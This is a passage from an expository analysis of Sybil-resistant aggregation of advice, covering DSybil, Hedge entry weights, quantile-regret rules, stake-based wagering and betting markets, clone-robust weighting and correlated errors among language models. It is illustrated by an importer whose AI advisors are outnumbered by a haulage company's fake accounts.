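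The number is so small because voting on Digg is heavy-tailed, meaning a few people vote far more than everyone else. A random 1 per cent of half a million users will include some of them. Removing the 100 most active voters from the data left $D$ at about five. Voting was also heavy-tailed in four other datasets of votes and ratings for films, books and programming news.

Yu and colleagues then calculated how much harm an attack could do to a hypothetical reader who picks 20 stories a day from a list of 100 good and 100 bad ones. Digg didn't publish negative votes, so the researchers treated every real story as good and added 100 invented bad ones each day. The average real story had 1,239 honest votes, about 12 of them from guides.

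| Situation | Bad stories among those recommended |
|---|---|
| No attack | 1.3% |
| Up to 10 billion fake voters per story, from the first day | at most about 12% |
| The same attack after one day of use | at most about 6% |
| The same attack after a month of use | at most about 4% |

Random picks would have been bad half the time. Earlier use helps because fewer accounts share the starting trust, so the guides get more of it and keep it when the fakes arrive.

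The figures for attacks are upper limits that Yu and colleagues calculated from their formula and the voting records. They couldn't simulate the worst possible attack because they didn't know how to construct it, but they did simulate three simpler ones. In the most obvious one, the fakes voted only for bad stories, which had no effect because those accounts never gained any trust. In the other two, the fakes built up trust before using it, and did less damage than the calculated limits.

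The calculation is convincing about vote counts but less convincing about readers' tastes. It assigned guides at random and counted every real story as good, so a guide could never mislead the reader. On a real site, people who usually agree with a reader will sometimes recommend a story the reader dislikes.

### Why the two results don't conflict

DSybil allows an unlimited number of identities over time, but its loss bound still needs a limit on $M$, the number that can vote for one story. If $M$ grows without end, so does the loss. Resnick and Sami's limit covers every account the attacker ever uses, because each new account starts with a little influence that the attacker can use to lie. DSybil gives new accounts no trust at first. It divides a fixed amount of trust among newcomers only when a random pick has turned out well, so opening more accounts shrinks each share without increasing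 the total.

DSybil also doesn't guarantee that the damage stays below a fixed $c$. Its loss includes both bad advice followed and good advice missed, and the total may grow with $D \log M$. The loss can therefore grow logarithmically with the number of fakes, as it can with the Influence Limiter.

Something outside the algorithm has to keep $M$ finite. Yu and colleagues propose computational puzzles, small calculations that a computer must finish before an account may vote. Once a story attracts more than, say, a billion votes, every account has to solve a new one-minute puzzle each week. If people can vote on a story for one week, voting spans at most two calendar weeks, so an attacker who wants 10 billion votes must solve at least 5 billion puzzles in one of them. If hijacked computers are switched on half the time, the attacker needs about a million of them. A single puzzle at registration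 wouldn't work, because the attacker could collect accounts for years and use them all at once.

This is a very weak defense by ordinary standards. Douceur had already pointed out that an attacker with more computing power can pass any such test more often. It is enough for DSybil because ten times as many votes adds only three or four doublings for each guide.

The assumption about honest voters matters more. If $D$ on Digg had been 240, the formula would have allowed more than 50,000 bad recommendations in a year when the reader saw only about 7,200 stories. DSybil would then guarantee nothing, even with the same number of fakes and the same total number of honest votes. Yu and colleagues point out that extra honest users help little if they vote for the same stories as existing ones. Copying every honest user ten times only subtracts a little from the logarithm. But if each honest user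 votes on ten times as many stories, $D$ falls to about a tenth, and the bound falls with it.

### When the honest share shrinks

Yan and Van Roy's distortion bound, described earlier, depends on the fake share of the data, $r$, not on the number of accounts. It applies to recommenders they call linear. A linear recommender estimates the probability of each possible set of ratings, and its estimate from combined data is the average of its estimates from each part alone, weighted by the size of each part.

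The bound follows almost directly from this property. If the honest data alone would give a set of ratings probability $P$, the combined data give it at least $(1-r)P$, because the fakes' contribution can't be negative. The fakes can therefore reduce the probability of a user's true ratings by a factor of at most $1/(1-r)$. This factor applies to the whole set of ratings, so the distortion per item shrinks as the user's history grows.

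Nearest-neighbor methods have no such limit. Yan and Van Roy give an example in which honest users agree about everything but each has left some products unrated. An attacker makes one fake twin for every honest user. The twin copies all of the honest user's ratings and fills the gaps with wrong ones. When the system looks for people who resemble a new user and have rated the next product, it finds three groups of equal size:

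- honest users who rated the product correctly
- their twins, who copied that rating
- twins of honest users who had left the product unrated, and who rate it wrongly.

The system predicts two thirds instead of 1. This happens at every second product, no matter how many ratings the new user has given, because each rating eliminates honest users and twins at the same rate.

Yan and Van Roy also tested the difference on film ratings from Netflix. They used 4,000 people's ratings of 500 films as honest data and another 1,000 people's ratings as test data. They then added enough fake profiles to make up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the data. Each fake profile gave top marks to the same half of the films and plausible random marks to the others. The linear method and a related one that becomes linear with enough data stayed within the theoretical bound, while the nearest-neighbor method far exceeded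 it. For users with long histories, the first two methods were also more accurate than the nearest-neighbor method when there was no attack.

This experiment used one kind of attack, and the bound covers only average distortion. An attacker who cares about a single film, or a single shipment, could distort that prediction badly without moving the average much. The bound also doesn't cover unlimited fakes, because as they multiply, $r$ approaches 1 and the bound grows without limit. The system in the earlier example needed about 920 ratings from each user when 99 per cent of the data was fake, and it needs about 2,300 at 99.999 per cent. Each further tenfold cut in the honest share adds another 460.

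### Paying dues

So far, newcomers have had to wait because their quality is unknown. Friedman and Resnick's "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" gives a reason to distrust newcomers even when everyone is capable of behaving well: a cheat can always come back under a new name.

In the best stable arrangement Friedman and Resnick find, established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it. They call this paying dues. It is wasteful, because a cheated newcomer loses more than the veteran gains. A newcomer who stays recovers part of the loss later by collecting dues from others. If people stay for a long time, each person's net lifetime loss is about half of what a player earns from one round of cooperation. This loss is small, but the theorem described earlier shows that no stable arrangement can avoid much of it.

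A harsher arrangement seems to avoid dues altogether. Everyone cooperates with newcomers, but if anyone ever cheats, everyone stops cooperating for good. In theory the threat keeps people honest, but one malicious player or one typing mistake is enough to trigger it.

These dues don't grow with the number of names, because they only have to outweigh what a player gains by cheating once and starting again. The wait in Resnick and Sami's result does grow, because it has to screen out lucky guessers. An importer needs to worry about both lucky guessers and knowledgeable advisors who may be willing to abandon their names for one profitable lie.

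Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees, but these can shut out poor, honest members while failing to deter rich cheats. They prefer once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. A trusted intermediary checks who each person is and issues one identifier per person for each community. A technique called a blind signature keeps the person's name secret. The intermediary signs the identifier without seeing it, much as someone could sign a document inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Members distrust anyone who arrives without such an identifier. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without dues. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the scheme limits each real person to one identity in the community.

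### Which of these assumptions fit AI advisors?

AI advisors satisfy DSybil's coverage assumption better than Digg's users do, because a program can answer every question the importer asks, while a person reads only a few dozen stories a day. If one good advisor answers every question, the dimension is 1.

The assumption that a guide hardly ever recommends anything bad is harder to meet. Yu and colleagues show that an occasional mistake adds only a constant to the loss, because the reader makes one bad choice and the guide needs one more doubling to recover. In the importer's case, that constant is at most about five wrong mornings. An honest advisor that is right 90 per cent of the time makes about 100 mistakes in 1,000 mornings, which could add 500 wrong mornings to the bound, as many as the importer would expect from tossing a coin. The Influence Limiter suits such advisors better because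 it allows for their mistakes, but it needs a limit on the total number of accounts ever opened. DSybil can do without that limit only if some advisors are nearly always right.

AI products also change often. If a vendor enters each new model under a new name, every version starts with no trust and adds to $D$. With yearly versions over four years, $D$ is 4, and the bound with 990 copies rises from 48 wrong mornings to 192. With quarterly versions, the bound is 768, which guarantees nothing. The vendor could keep the old name instead, but then the importer would be trusting a new model because of its predecessor's record.

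Puzzles would restrain AI advisors very little. One computer running all week can solve 10,080 one-minute puzzles, enough to keep about ten thousand accounts voting, and all of these accounts can pass on a single model's answer. For the importer's two-answer version of DSybil with one perfect advisor, the bound with ten thousand accounts is 64 wrong mornings. A thousand such computers would raise it only to 104. Because the bound grows logarithmically with the number of accounts, even this weak limit is useful, provided that the honest advisor is in fact perfect.

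The importer could limit $M$ directly by consulting at most 1,000 advisors on any question, but it would have to choose which ones. Choosing at random removes honest advisors in the same proportion as fakes, on average. If ten of a million applicants are honest and the importer draws 1,000 at random, it has only about a 1 per cent chance of including even one honest advisor.

Yan and Van Roy's bound is useful only if the honest share stays above a fixed level, and the importer also has no reason to assume this when sign-up is open. An identifier for each company would help more, because the haulage company's 990 accounts would count as one advisor unless it set up subsidiaries. The intermediary would have to identify the party that controls the advice, because an identifier for each program would let the company enter as many copies as before.

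The importer can shorten the wait if its advisors are software. Resnick and Sami's argument depends on how many scored answers the importer has seen, and the importer can collect these in an afternoon by asking a new advisor about 140 old shipments. By the rough count above, that is enough to distinguish an advisor with 70 per cent accuracy from the luckiest of a million guessers. Questions with more possible answers would require fewer rounds. For example, if the importer asked which of 1,000 equally likely time slots a shipment had cleared in, requiring two correct answers would eliminate nearly all of the guessers. The advisor must not have been able to look up the old outcomes or learn them in training. The test also measures only skill, so a haulage company that knows the customs office well can answer all 140 questions honestly and lie later.

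## Can entry weights or stakes make copying useless?

A thousand accounts outweigh ten because Hedge gives every account the same entry weight. The importer could instead fix the combined weight of all newcomers, or assign weight in proportion to the money each account stakes. In both cases, opening more accounts only divides the same total weight into smaller shares.

### A fixed budget for newcomers

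Hedge's proof works for any entry weights that add up to 1. Suppose the importer splits 0.9 equally among its ten incumbents and 0.1 equally among all newcomers, and a million accounts apply. Each incumbent then has an entry weight of 0.09, and each newcomer has one ten-millionth. The logarithm in the regret bound's term $\ln(1/w_i)/\eta$ is about 2.4 for an incumbent and 16.1 for a newcomer, whereas with equal entry weights it would be 13.8 for everyone.

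If the incumbents are always right and the million newcomers are copies that are always wrong, the copies start with 10 per cent of the weight instead of more than 99.99 per cent, and they never have a majority. At a learning rate of 0.074, their total harm falls from about 155 points to about 1.5. A second million copies would not increase the harm, because all two million would share the same 10 per cent.

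Splitting the entry weight among newcomers delays the honest ones. Suppose the incumbents are mediocre and lose 0.3 every morning, while one of the million newcomers is always right and the rest are copies that are always wrong. The good newcomer needs about 718 working mornings, or nearly three years at 250 a year, to outweigh everyone else. If it had applied alone and received the whole 0.1, it would have needed 99. With equal entry weights it would have needed about 188, because the importer lowers the weight of the copies much faster than that of the mediocre incumbents.

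Whether the budget helps the importer therefore depends on how good the incumbents are. If they are perfect, it saves the importer about 150 points. If the only perfect advisor is a newcomer, the importer loses about 217 points before it learns this, compared with 186 under equal weights.

A low entry weight does much less harm under a different loss function. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* gives rules whose regret under certain losses is at most $\ln N/\eta$, which does not grow with the number of rounds. For the squared gap, $\eta$ can be as high as 2, though the combined forecast is then no longer exactly the weighted average. The good newcomer's entry weight then adds at most 8.1 points to the importer's total squared loss, however long the run. With $\eta = 2$, 990 copies that are completely wrong lose their majority of the weight to ten perfect advisors after three mornings.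 No rule can guarantee such a fixed bound for the absolute gap, which is the importer's loss if it books trucks in proportion to the forecast.

The importer must also divide the budget when it doesn't know how many accounts will apply. Chernov and Vovk prove their bounds for infinitely many advisors, as long as the entry weights sum to at most 1. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (Luo and Schapire, 2015) uses weights of this kind, giving advisors that enter in round $t$ weight proportional to $1/t^2$.

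The importer could use the same series to set aside a fixed part of the 0.1 for each day's applicants to split. A vendor that applies alone on day 300 would then have a logarithm of 14.2. If a million copies applied on the same day, its logarithm would rise to 28.0, but copies that apply on other days would not affect it. The haulage company would have to submit copies every day to reduce the weight of every honest newcomer, and a vendor that sees many applicants could wait until the next day.

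### Admitting latecomers at the importer's own record

The budget limits the newcomers' combined starting weight, but the importer must still decide what record to give them for the mornings they missed. A clean record gave new accounts a large advantage over honest incumbents that had made ordinary errors, and it let the haulage company keep control forever by replacing its accounts every night.

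The alternative is to act as if a newcomer had repeated the importer's own forecast on every morning before it arrived. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) uses this convention for a pool in which some predictors are "asleep", meaning they give no advice. If the importer's total loss so far is $\hat L$, a newcomer with entry weight $w$ starts at $w e^{-\eta \hat L}$. Among predictors with the same entry weight, a newcomer therefore starts with less weight than incumbents that have done better than the importer and more than those that have done worse. Chernov and Vovk note that their bounds are easy to adapt to latecomers, with regret to each one counted from its arrival.

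In the earlier pool, 100 incumbents had each lost 20 points, and 14 clean accounts were enough for a majority. The importer has also lost 20 points, so the 14 new accounts now start with the same weight as the incumbents and hold 12 per cent of the total weight.

The nightly replacement of accounts also stops working. Suppose ten honest advisors are always right, and the haulage company brings in 990 new accounts every morning, all of them wrong. Each morning the importer loses more than the honest advisors do, and their advantage over any newcomer grows by the difference. At a learning rate of 0.074, the honest advisors regain a majority of the weight after about 75 mornings. The importer loses about 150 points over 10,000 mornings. It would have lost more than 9,900 if every new account had started with no losses on its record.

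This method is weak when the incumbents agree. If ten good incumbents always agree with one another, the importer's forecast is the same as theirs, so they never beat the importer or build up an advantage, however many years they serve. If 990 copies then arrive with the importer's own record and the same entry weight each, they hold 99 per cent of the weight on the first day. The importer needs the budget as well, because the borrowed record doesn't limit the number of accounts.

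*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada, 2017) gives efficient rules for a pool that unknown forecasters may join in every round, without needing to know in advance how many will come. The task is harder if the importer also wants to do as well as the best sequence of different advisors, because the number of weights a naive method needs may then grow exponentially with the length of the run.

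### Comparing the importer with the best fraction of the pool

Some theorists change the standard of comparison instead. Quantile regret is the importer's total loss minus the loss that the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pool stays within. With 1,000 advisors and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the importer compares itself with the hundredth best. Chernov and Vovk prove that, for every $\varepsilon$ at once, a rule exists whose quantile regret after $T$ rounds is at most

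$$2\sqrt{T\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}} + 7\sqrt{T}.$$

The number of advisors doesn't appear in the guarantee, but bad copies still weaken it by reducing the fraction of the pool that is good. If one of ten advisors is good and the haulage company adds 990 bad copies, at least 90 of the 100 advisors in the best tenth are copies. To get a guarantee relative to the good advisor, the importer must lower $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001.

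The table gives the resulting bounds on regret to the good advisor over 1,000 mornings. The last row comes from *A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* (Luo, 2026) and assumes the least favorable case.

| Rule | Ten advisors | 990 copies added | 999,990 copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, tuned to the pool size | 34 | 59 | 83 |
| Chernov and Vovk | 317 | 388 | 456 |
| Luo and Schapire | 133 | 177 | 228 |
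| Luo | 201 | 282 | 379 |

Adding the copies makes every bound worse, and the rules designed for quantile regret have higher bounds here than Hedge. Their bounds are higher because they hold at every $\varepsilon$ and every length of run without tuning. These rules have an advantage when the copies are of a good advisor. If the company adds 990 copies of the good advisor, Luo and Schapire's bound drops from 133 to about 103.

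Entry weights can keep copies from weakening the guarantee. In Chernov and Vovk's theorem, $\varepsilon$ can stand for the good advisors' share of the entry weight instead of their share of the headcount. If the good advisor is an incumbent with an entry weight of 0.09, $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.09, whoever else applies. Luo and Schapire's rule and Luo's rule can use unequal entry weights in the same way. This isn't true of every adaptive rule. Luo and Schapire point out that the known bound for an earlier rule, Adapt-ML-Prod, contains $\ln N$ even when the entry weights favor the right advisor.

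### How the quantile rules treat copies

The bounds describe the worst case, and these rules can do much better against the crude attack. NormalHedge, the first of them, gives no weight to an advisor that has done worse than the importer. Among the other advisors, weight rises steeply with the importer's regret to the advisor. In the version that Freund and colleagues analyze, an advisor to which the importer has regret $x > 0$ gets weight proportional to $x\,e^{x^2/2t}$. Here $t$ measures elapsed time, but it increases only when the advisors' losses differ.

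Luo and Schapire's rule, AdaNormalHedge, gives each advisor its own clock $C$, the sum of the absolute differences between the importer's loss and the advisor's. With $R$ for the importer's regret to the advisor, the weight is proportional to

$$e^{[R+1]_+^2/3(C+1)} - e^{[R-1]_+^2/3(C+1)},$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Newcomers start with $R = C = 0$, which again gives them the importer's own record. An advisor that has lost at least one point more than the importer has no weight at all.

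If ten advisors are always right and 990 copies are always wrong, the formula gives the copies a majority of the weight for the first six mornings. Their share falls to 48 per cent on the seventh and is zero from the eighth.

| Attack on ten perfect advisors | Total harm, Hedge at η = 0.074 | Total harm, AdaNormalHedge |
|---|---|---|
| 990 copies, always wrong | 62 | 6 |
| 999,990 copies, always wrong | 155 | 26 |
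| 990 new copies every morning for 10,000 mornings | about 150 | about 35 |

Waiting to lie doesn't lengthen the takeover either. On mornings when all advisors give the same answer, the importer has no regret to any of them, so $R$ and $C$ don't change. Copies that agree with the honest advisors for 1,000 mornings before lying take over for six mornings, the same as copies that lie from the start. They still have 99 per cent of the weight on the first of those mornings, which may be the one with the vaccines.

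Accounts that guess at random do better against AdaNormalHedge than accounts that lie. If 999,990 accounts toss coins and ten honest advisors are right 70 per cent of the time, the honest advisors need roughly 340 mornings to reach half of the weight. With Hedge tuned for 1,000 rounds, they needed about 220. The daily disagreements raise every advisor's $C$, and a higher $C$ reduces the effect of the same regret on an advisor's weight.

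A second-order bound replaces the number of rounds with a measure of how much the advisors' losses differ from the importer's. If everyone agrees on most mornings, both the measure and the bound stay small. Freund and colleagues prove such a bound for their version of NormalHedge, but it still depends on the size of the pool, because the clock must start at about 3,800 times $\ln N$. For 1,000 advisors this is 26,000, and the bound over 1,000 mornings can be as high as 823 points, which is almost no guarantee. They report that they have since improved the bound to the order of $\sqrt{(V + \ln N)\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$, where $V$ is the measure of disagreement. Luo's rule avoids the high starting value, but its bound still grows, though very slowly, with the number of rounds.

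These results mean that the importer can use a quantile rule without guessing the length of the run, and that consistent liars lose their weight within days. But copies can still be useful, because all the rules give 990 new accounts 99 per cent of the first forecast unless the importer has limited their entry weight.

### Why splitting a stake gains nothing

An entry-weight budget needs someone to decide who counts as an incumbent. The importer can avoid that decision by having each advisor put down a stake and weighting forecasts by stake. Then 990 accounts that stake €100 in total count for as much as one account that stakes €100.

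The payments must also leave no reason to split. Lambert and colleagues (2008) study self-financed wagering, in which the advisors' own stakes pay for all the rewards. Here is a simple rule of this type. Advisor $i$ stakes $m_i$ and makes a forecast. Its score $s_i$ is 1 minus the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Write $\bar s$ for the average score of all advisors, weighted by stake. In the evening, advisor $i$ gets back

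$$m_i\,(1 + s_i - \bar s).$$

Advisors that beat the average make money and the others lose it. The gains and losses cancel, so the importer pays nothing. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so no advisor can lose more than its stake.

Now suppose one party controls several accounts. They stake $G$ in total and have an average score of $g$, weighted by stake, while all the other advisors stake $H$ and have an average score of $h$. The party's profit is

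$$G(g - \bar s) = \frac{GH}{G+H}\,(g-h).$$

If all of a party's accounts give the same forecast, the party earns exactly what it would earn with one account.

A party can't gain by having its accounts give different forecasts either. Squared loss is convex, so the average loss of several forecasts is never lower than the loss of their average. For example, two equally weighted accounts that say 1 and 0.8 have an average loss of 0.02 if the shipment clears customs and 0.82 if it doesn't. A single account that says 0.9 would lose 0.01 or 0.81, which is 0.01 less in each case.

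Suppose the haulage company stakes €100 on a forecast of 0.9, while the honest advisors stake a total of €900 on 0.2. The importer's stake-weighted forecast is 0.27. If the shipment fails to clear, the company loses €69.30, whether it used one account or split the stake across 990. Under equal entry weights, 990 such accounts and ten honest ones produced a forecast of 0.893.

Deposits also discourage accounts like those that sent random signals to Numerai, because every account has to put down money and each guess loses money on average.

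The rule disadvantages honest advisors because the same inequality that punishes splitting also rewards separate vendors for colluding. Suppose two vendors with equal stakes believe 0.9 and 0.5. If they agree to both report 0.7, their average squared loss falls by 0.04 whatever the outcome, and they take the difference from everyone else. The importer's forecast that morning is unchanged, but the importer can no longer learn which of the two vendors is better.

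Imitating a good forecast also remains profitable. Suppose a good advisor with a score of 0.96 stakes €10, and other advisors that score 0.75 stake a total of €90. The good advisor earns €1.89. If an imitator sees its forecast and stakes €90 on the same number, the good advisor's profit falls to €0.99 and the imitator makes €8.95 without doing any work. The importer can prevent advisors from copying each other's forecasts by collecting them sealed, but an imitator can still copy an earlier method if the vendor has published it.

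### Markets in which wealth is weight

The wagering rule settles each morning separately, but in a betting market an advisor's winnings can carry over and give it more influence the next day. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock study markets of Kelly bettors, who bet to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. A Kelly bettor who believes a shipment has a 70 per cent chance of clearing puts 70 per cent of its wealth on "clears" and 30 per cent on "doesn't clear". Those who backed the right outcome then share all the money in proportion to what they put on it.

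Let $w_i$ be advisor $i$'s share of all the wealth and $p_i$ its probability that the shipment clears. The share of the money on "clears" is

$$\pi = \sum_i w_i\,p_i,$$

which is the market's price and also the wealth-weighted average of the forecasts. If the shipment clears, advisor $i$'s share becomes $w_i p_i/\pi$. This is Hedge with a learning rate of 1 under logarithmic loss. It is also Bayes' rule, with wealth in the place of prior belief.

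An advisor's share of the money can't exceed 1, so multiplying the updates together shows that the market's total logarithmic loss exceeds advisor $i$'s by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is the advisor's starting share. Splitting into several accounts gains nothing here either, because the group ends the morning with the same total wealth as one account that held all their money and gave their wealth-weighted average forecast.

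The market also puts a price on harm. Suppose honest advisors with total wealth $H$ all give the same forecasts, and the haulage company bets against them. Every morning the honest advisors' wealth grows by the ratio of the probability they gave to the actual outcome to the probability the market gave it. The logarithm of that ratio is the importer's regret for the morning. If the honest advisors leave their winnings in the market, causing a total regret of $r$ therefore costs the company

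$$H\,(e^{r}-1).$$

The company can bring in fresh money under fresh names every day, and the formula still holds.

Suppose the honest advisors have €10,000 in the market and report 0.2. The company also bets €10,000 and reports 0.9, which moves the forecast to 0.55. The shipment doesn't clear, and the company loses €7,778. The honest advisors now have €17,778, so the company must bet that much to have the same influence again. If this keeps happening, the company's fifth lie costs it about €78,000.

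### When lying is worth the money

These sums discourage an attacker that wants to make money in the market, but the haulage company makes its money from trucks. If one false forecast brings in €10,000 in extra bookings, the company gains by spending €7,778 on it. Repeated lies soon become too expensive, as long as the honest advisors don't withdraw their winnings, but a single lie on an important morning remains cheap. Until then the company can agree with the honest advisors and lose only the interest on its stake.

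The importer could demand larger stakes on the morning of the vaccine cargo. An error then may do 1,000 times the harm of an ordinary one, so stakes would have to rise by roughly the same factor to deter the company equally well. Honest vendors would have to raise that money too, and if they can't, the company can dominate the forecast with a smaller sum than before.

Stakes also favor rich advisors over good ones, at least at first. Suppose a vendor starts with one hundred-thousandth of the wealth, says 0.9 every morning and is right 90 per cent of the time. It typically takes about 31 mornings to own half of the money if everyone else says 0.5, and about 314 if everyone else says 0.8. A good newcomer therefore takes longest to catch up when the rich incumbents are nearly as good, which is also when the delay harms the importer least.

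The calculation assumes that the vendor bets everything it has. A vendor that bets only a fraction of its wealth and keeps the rest in cash has the same effect as a bettor who stakes everything but whose belief lies between the vendor's and the market's. Betting less protects the vendor from ruin, but its wealth grows more slowly. A small AI company might reasonably refuse to bet at all and sell its forecasts for a fee elsewhere.

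The importer could remove the advantage of wealth by giving every vendor the same amount of play money. But the haulage company's 990 accounts would then receive 990 allowances, and the company would regain its 99 per cent share. A fixed total for all newcomers would prevent this, but it would be equivalent to the entry-weight budget, and honest newcomers would have to share it with the copies.

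## Can copies among AI advisors be recognised?

Stakes make extra accounts useless even if nobody knows which accounts belong together. An importer that doesn't want to charge its advisors could instead try to recognize the copies and count each group once. This is harder with AI advisors than with most other sources, because a copy costs almost nothing to make and separate advisors often behave like copies.

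### Many accounts, few owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), became popular around the end of January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and edit the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners. Wiz's own account, *Hacking Moltbook*, gives an average of 88 agents per owner. The site had no limit on sign-ups, so a short program could register millions of agents. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person posing as one. Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that the number of agents had passed 1.6 million.

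The average doesn't show how many owners ran a single agent and how many ran thousands, and owning many agents doesn't prove bad intent. But if the importer's pool had the same ratio, its 1,000 advisors would belong to about 11 owners. The site's reputation scores were no better protected than its membership figures. Wiz could change live posts, and notes that this casts doubt on the votes and reputation scores as well.

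### Separate models, shared mistakes

Advisors with different owners may still give the importer much the same advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. It considers only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

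Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models. Accuracy predicted shared mistakes better than having the same company did on the first leaderboard, but on the second, having the same company or a similar design predicted them better.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Write $\bar\phi$ for the average correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. A panel of $k$ models is then worth about

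$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391 on the main set of 1,000 questions, so the nine models were worth 2.18. By the same formula, a thousand such models would be worth 2.55.

All nine models were wrong together on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would have reached about 94 per cent. Some of the questions are ambiguous, so an "error" may be a reasonable minority reading. But shared difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, accounted for only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall on these questions.

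Other tasks give similar results. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software, and their answers were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. However, at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

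Hedge still guarantees that the importer will do nearly as well as its best advisor, but correlated errors remove the extra benefit a designer might hope for from a large pool, which is that mistakes cancel out. Weighting models by accuracy doesn't restore this benefit. Kohli tried that and another established method, and even with access to the right answers, they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting.

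Shared mistakes don't prove shared control either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared models from two companies on 46 questions, and suggests that similar training, common misconceptions or faulty questions could each explain why the models gave the same wrong answers. An importer that treated every pair of models with shared mistakes as one vendor's copies would often accuse honest competitors.

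### Letting similar advisors share one weight

The importer could skip the accusation and simply give similar advisors less weight. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, develop a rule of this kind for news feeds, where a campaign can post the same claim in thousands of slightly different versions. They call it clone-robust weighting. The operator first chooses a measure of distance between any two posts, and a distance $\alpha$ beyond which posts count as unrelated. The rule must then meet several requirements:

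- every post keeps some weight, so nobody can erase a post by copying it
- posts in equivalent positions get equal weight, and nearby posts get similar weight
- a small change to a post changes the weights only a little
- near-copies of one post take almost no weight from posts at least $\alpha$ away from it.

The simplest rule that meets them works like this for the importer's advisors.

1. Pick a radius $r$ and link every two advisors whose distance is at most $r$.
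2. Put linked advisors in one class if they have exactly the same links to everyone else.
3. Give each class the same weight, and divide it equally among the members.
4. Repeat for every radius from 0 to $\alpha$, and average the results.

Averaging makes the weight of a group rise gradually as its members move apart. Any single fixed radius would be easy to exploit, because accounts just outside it would all count in full. An earlier paper, *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), proposed rules for points in ordinary geometric space, while the newer construction works with any measure of distance.

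Suppose the importer's ten honest advisors are unrelated to one another and to the haulage company's 990 copies. If the copies are identical, there are eleven classes at every radius, and the copies share one eleventh of the weight instead of 99 per cent. The company can respond by making its copies differ. The table shows what it gains if the copies are all equally far apart.

| Distance between any two copies | Copies' share of the weight |
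|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 5% of α | 14% |
| 25% of α | 32% |
| 50% of α | 54% |
| α or more | 99% |

In the first four rows, raising the number of copies to a million adds less than one percentage point. Berriaud and colleagues prove a general bound on the effect of near-copies that depends on how far they spread, not on how many there are. The bound is very loose, and in this example it guarantees nothing once the copies are more than about 0.4 per cent of $\alpha$ apart. In their own test, which used invented posts scattered on a plane, the rule cut a campaign of 20 variants from nearly half of the feed to about the share of a few independent posts.

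### What should the distance measure?

An attacker that knows $\alpha$ can space its copies just beyond that distance. Berriaud and colleagues answer that variants far enough apart may stop supporting the same claim, so the operator can set $\alpha$ at the distance where this happens. This may hold for news posts, but it doesn't hold for the explanations that advisors send with their forecasts. The importer averages the numbers, so an account that writes about port strikes and one that writes about missing paperwork push the result equally far if both forecast 0.9. A language model can produce as many different explanations as the company wants.

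Measuring the distance between the forecasts themselves makes copies harder to disguise. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the ten honest advisors all say 0.2, and the 990 copies all say 0.9. The two groups count equally, so the combined forecast is 0.55, compared with 0.893 if each advisor had equal weight. The company can raise the forecast to 0.725 by dividing its accounts among 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which makes three groups against one. Adding a fourth group at 0.7 would lower it.

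But the rule now counts the ten honest advisors as one. Without an attack, if a single mistaken advisor had said 0.9, the simple average would have been 0.26. The clone-robust forecast would still be 0.55, because the rule gives the lone dissenter as much weight as the ten advisors that had each worked out the right answer. In the test with invented posts, six similar posts from unconnected users also lost weight along with the campaign's posts. Berriaud and colleagues accept that any defense based on distance has this effect when genuine agreement looks the same as coordination.

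The problem gets worse as advisors improve, because good forecasts of the same shipment are close together. An importer that applied the discount every morning would keep treating ten advisors as one, no matter how good their records were.

It is much safer to apply the discount only to entry weights and let Hedge adjust the weights from there. With ten perfect advisors counted as one and a learning rate of 0.074, a single advisor that is always wrong does about 9.6 points of total harm, compared with 1.3 under equal entry weights. If there are 990 copies of the wrong advisor, the harm is still about 9.6, compared with 62 under equal entry weights. The discount therefore adds about eight points of harm when there is one wrong advisor, but prevents more than 50 in an attack. This works only because the importer eventually sees the outcomes, without which the ten advisors would never regain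 their weight.

### A report that adds no information

Similarity can mislead in both directions, since copies can look different and independent advisors can look alike. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, a preprint by a single researcher, therefore defines redundancy by information instead. Let $\Theta$ be the truth the importer wants to know, $R$ the reports it already has and $Z$ a new one. The new report is an "epistemic Sybil" if

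$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0.$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $\Theta$ that remains after reading $R$. If it is zero, the new report should not change the importer's belief, no matter who sent it or how original it sounds.

Copies differ from Sybil advisors, which are defined by who owns them. Two rival vendors that both repeat the port authority's morning bulletin add nothing to each other, although nobody controls both. The haulage company might run one account that reads customs filings and another that watches the docks, and each could add something to the other as long as the company lets them report honestly.

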